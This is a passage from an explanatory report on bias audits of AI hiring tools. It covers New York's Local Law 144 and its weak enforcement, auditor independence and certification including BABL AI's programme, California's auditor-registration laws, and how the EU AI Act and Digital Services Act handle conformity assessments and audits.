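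Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fairly even-handed, but employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them, because a low ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination claim. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

A later search found more audits, but still from very few employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit made public between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in only 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

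Interviews with people who work under the law help explain the low numbers. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. In nine interviews, auditors called the 0.8 line a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients, though it isn't in the New York law. The sample is small, some auditors with published audits declined interviews, and two of the researchers also worked on the student study. But the interviews support Brown's prediction that employers would use the definition to avoid an audit.

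Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had also led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, since recruiters can be biased too and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

### Enforcement

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring software, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000 in fines, but enforcement is weak because the city rarely looks for violations.

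In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP relies mainly on complaints, but the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

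DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including problems with auditors' independence and the data they used. These were companies that researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as publishing audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The review could not show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't.

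DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, so the refusal looks like a choice about priorities.

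The promised improvements could make published audits more reliable, but they will do little about employers who have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The city hasn't changed the law's scope either. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but it sets no deadline for completing the study and doesn't change the audit requirement. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on sightseeing guides, pedicabs and funeral prices, but none on hiring tools. The definition that Brown asked the department to delete will therefore probably remain in force until at least the middle of 2027.

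## Who may audit: independence, certification and the EU AI Act

Anyone without ties to the employer or vendor can audit a hiring tool in New York. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam or hold a licence, and the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but many more rules govern that relationship, and Brown wants to copy them for algorithm auditing. He and his colleagues admit that the field has hardly any of them yet.

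### The rules in finance

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A firm that earns consulting fees from a client has a reason to avoid giving that client an unfavorable audit. The Act therefore bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It also set up a board that writes standards for these auditors, inspects them and can fine them.

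Lam and colleagues treat this as a model. They call an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company it audits, or if the company pays it but strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. They list measures that other researchers have proposed, including a ban on selling other services, legal liability for false assurance and letting the government choose the auditor, but don't choose between them. They want auditors to learn how to test software and how accountants weigh evidence and control quality. They also want regulators to have the power to appoint auditors, approve standards and enforce the law.

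Very little of this exists for algorithms. Auditors learn mostly on the job, and the industry has not widely adopted any set of criteria. Almost nothing stops an auditor from winning business by making its audits easy to pass, so clients can go "opinion shopping" for the auditor most likely to give a favourable result.

Suppose a vendor asks three firms to audit its CV-ranking program. The first declines because it advised the vendor last year. The second wants a risk assessment and records from every client. The third wants one spreadsheet and promises a report in two weeks. The vendor can hire the third without breaking New York's rules, and applicants will never learn that it approached the other two. By contrast, an American listed company that replaces its auditor must announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, which gives investors some warning.

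Lam and colleagues write that, under these conditions, an auditor that stays strictly independent takes a business risk. This complaint serves BABL AI's interests, since its New York audits go beyond what the law requires and it presumably loses work to less demanding rivals. But auditors do have an incentive to be less strict, and the State Comptroller's review of published audits found possible problems with auditors' independence.

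Copying finance would not solve everything, because experts still disagree about which mathematical definition of fairness to use. Even an independent, well-trained auditor may therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and a supervisor can punish auditors only for breaking rules that already exist.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none. Lam and colleagues use the term "audit-washing", from Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023), for audits that distract from harms or even excuse them. The vendor in the example could publish its easy audit on its website, and an employer might reasonably take it as evidence that the program is fair.

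The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits risk entrenching the industry's power and drawing attention away from structural remedies. A city that has required a bias audit may feel it has dealt with a tool it should have banned. Sloane and colleagues' argument about false premises supports a similar concern, since a good audit result can make a tool look respectable even if it doesn't work.

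Brown's group acknowledges the danger of audit-washing and responds mainly by arguing for openness. If auditors publish their criteria and results, outsiders can see how little a weak audit covered. Lam and colleagues also worry about what the accounting scholar Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust", in which people who don't trust a company have to trust its auditor, who then needs auditing too. Publication helps because readers can check some of the work themselves.

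That is a reasonable answer to Goodman and Trehu but only a partial one to AI Now, because even an honest, fully published audit may leave open whether anyone should use the tool. Lam and colleagues say only that auditing can't solve every problem of accountability on its own.

Audits probably protect the software industry less well than AI Now fears, because its trade groups would otherwise be keener on them. When California considered a bill to register AI auditors, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Like BABL AI, the group complained that auditing lacked standards, rules of conduct and resources, but it concluded that lawmakers should prefer impact assessments, which companies can usually do themselves.

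### BABL AI's own conflicts

BABL AI sells audits, advice and auditor training, so it gains from almost any law that requires an audit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the wide adoption of audits is in their business interest. The disclosure gives readers reason to be careful, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

Keeping audit clients and advisory clients apart is the more useful safeguard, as Brown's own warning about auditors who consult for vendors implies. ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that BABL AI follows, also calls for independence rules at least as strict as the accounting profession's. But BABL AI is not an accounting firm, so no licensing board enforces those rules on it, and clients mostly have to take its word that it complies.

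Training creates a milder version of the problem. A vendor's compliance officer could learn from BABL AI how to write a risk assessment, then submit one to BABL AI for audit. BABL AI would then be auditing work done by its own method, and might be slow to notice flaws in that method. It could reduce the risk by disclosing in its audit reports whether it had trained the client's staff.

### The auditor certification

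BABL AI's AI and Algorithm Auditor Certification consists of five courses, a final project, an exam and an exit interview. According to BABL AI's *Are you ready for the AI-powered future?*, the courses cover machine learning, risk and impact assessment, AI governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. Each course takes about 30 hours over two weeks, and all five take about 150 hours.

The company also awards a certificate, which is easy to confuse with the certification. Anyone who scores at least 70 per cent in all five courses gets the certificate. The certification also requires the project, exam and interview, and candidates need a degree or equivalent and basic calculus and statistics.

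BABL AI lists a subscription to all its courses at $199 a month or $1,999 a year. A student who kept to the suggested pace would finish the five courses in ten weeks and pay about $600, if the exam costs nothing extra. The programme's page includes no pass rate or number of graduates, so outsiders can't tell how hard the exam is.

BABL AI's *Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor* certification is listed as "Advanced" on the badge site Credly. But the company warns on its course page that the training doesn't prepare anyone to audit without a more experienced auditor's supervision. The warning is sensible, since only one of the five courses is specifically about auditing. American accountants generally need to pass an exam and complete at least a year of supervised experience to get a licence. BABL AI's certification is better understood as an introduction to the job, and it may be just as useful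 to people who buy AI systems or manage their risks.

BABL AI says that "Big Four" accounting firms, government agencies and certification bodies trust its certification, but doesn't name them. The company issues the certification itself, and neither New York City's law nor California's new laws require auditors to hold it.

Lam and colleagues mention two other sources of training, ForHumanity University and the assessor course of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. ForHumanity and the IEEE publish criteria and train people to apply them, while BABL AI teaches more general skills and competes for audits itself. Brown is a fellow and board member at ForHumanity, so it is hardly a rival. Its director, Ryan Carrier, explained its role in the field to Brown in Lunchtime BABLing's *Why Algorithm Auditing Needs Standards*. Established professional bodies have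 also entered the market. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) lists certifications from the Institute of Internal Auditors and ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems.

Brown is also a founding member of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which Werner (2023) described as newly established that December. Its members come from the AI industry, universities and civil society, and it aims to organise the profession and promote standards. It can't license auditors or stop anyone from practising. BABL AI offers the association's members discounts on courses, so the association is also a source of customers for the company.

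### California's register

In April 2025, Brown spoke for the association at a California Assembly committee hearing on AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he introduced himself as a former professor at Iowa, which clarifies his position there. He compared AI audits to the financial audits that helped stabilise capital markets, and said the bill would build trust.

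Some legislators asked why the state should do this instead of a trade association. One, Carl DeMaio, also objected that the bill set no clear test for who could register. Brown replied that even a simple list would help, because the field was "a little bit of the Wild West". He said New York had given no guidelines at all on what it meant to be an auditor, which had caused trouble for auditors and their clients. This was an exaggeration. New York sets no qualifications for auditors, but it does exclude people with certain ties to the employer or vendor, a rule Brown had helped to tighten. DeMaio was not persuaded, and said later in the hearing that "there's no standard, but there's a club that we're creating."

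A week later, Werner (2025) reported in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* that BABL AI publicly supported the bill. The company does not seem to have taken a public position on the related SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026.

From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The requirement covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list their certifications and describe their methods, and each audit team must have the skills for the job, but auditors don't have to pass an exam to register. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. So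 DeMaio's objection still has merit, although the agency may add professional standards later.

The independence rules are stronger. An auditor may not examine a system or process that it substantially designed or ran for the client, so BABL AI couldn't audit a governance programme it had built. An auditor must also refuse the work if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This rule is vaguer than the list of banned services in Sarbanes-Oxley, and people could disagree about whether it bars auditing a client that buys only training.

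Legislators also weakened the rule against auditors taking jobs with clients. The 2025 bill barred this for a year after the audit. The final law only bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit, so the auditor could start negotiating the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their licensing board handles complaints about them.

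The law also differs from Brown's idea of an audit by requiring the auditor, where appropriate, to describe measures that would fix each problem it finds. Brown and Carrier's definitions leave that kind of coaching to advisers. The requirement helps clients, but an auditor that returns the next year may have to judge its own suggestions.

SB 813 creates a voluntary, more demanding status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish criteria for the status by January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must consider whether auditors have enough technical expertise and are free from the client's control. The client may pay them, but the fee can't depend on the result.

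The final version also gives companies less reason to look for an easy certificate. The 2025 version of the bill would have given a certified AI developer a legal presumption against liability for harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the law as passed, a court can consider an audit but does not have to treat it as decisive.

Neither law requires a company to have an audit. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. California has started by regulating auditors, while New York required audits first and gave little thought to who would carry them out. California's order is better, but the register will matter much more if the state later requires some audits.

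### Who checks AI in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider", usually the company that develops a system, is responsible for its conformity assessment. Article 43 determines whether the provider can do the assessment itself or needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose.

| High-risk system | Who does the assessment | Requirements apply from |
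|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts | Usually an outside body, as the product's safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

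A provider that assesses its own hiring tool checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the tool complies. A notified body reviews the same kinds of evidence and issues a certificate if the system passes, as WilmerHale's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains.

The AI Act's requirements for hiring tools were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). One reason was that the official standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work on them was continuing after the EU's institutions had agreed to the delay. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements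 they cover. Until the standards are ready, providers have to interpret broad terms in the Act themselves, and a provider of facial recognition can't use the standards to avoid an outside assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the Act's scheme for products neglects risks specific to AI because it relies on older product laws. A product normally counts as high-risk only if its own safety law already requires an outside check. Lawmakers may have decided whether to require that check based on the product's motors or cables, long before anyone put AI in it.

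Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and bars them from consulting work that would compromise their judgement, so Lam and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the Act offers no guidelines on auditors' independence. The gap is that the Act doesn't require providers of hiring tools to use a notified body.

BABL AI nevertheless sees the Act as a source of business. It offers independent audits (Werner, 2023, *What is an EU AI Act Conformity Assessment?*) and help preparing for conformity assessments (BABL AI, *What is the EU AI Act?*). It also sells a certification in the quality management systems the Act requires. On its course page, the company predicts that the EU will probably adopt the international assurance standards that BABL AI and the largest accounting firms already use. A hiring vendor might buy an audit to reassure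 customers, even though the Act doesn't require one.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is much closer to what Brown wants. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.

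The auditor must also give an opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Most AI audit rules require no stated outcome, and Lam and colleagues call this requirement the only exception. The auditor has to plan for the risks that the platform will break the rules, that the platform's controls will fail to prevent this, and that the audit will miss it.

The platform still chooses its auditor, so it can shop for a favorable opinion, and the Act creates no board to inspect the auditors. But the Act shows that lawmakers can restrict auditors' sale of other services and require a clear result without waiting for the profession to mature. LinkedIn is large enough to need such an audit, but a company whose software ranks the people who apply through LinkedIn can still assess itself.
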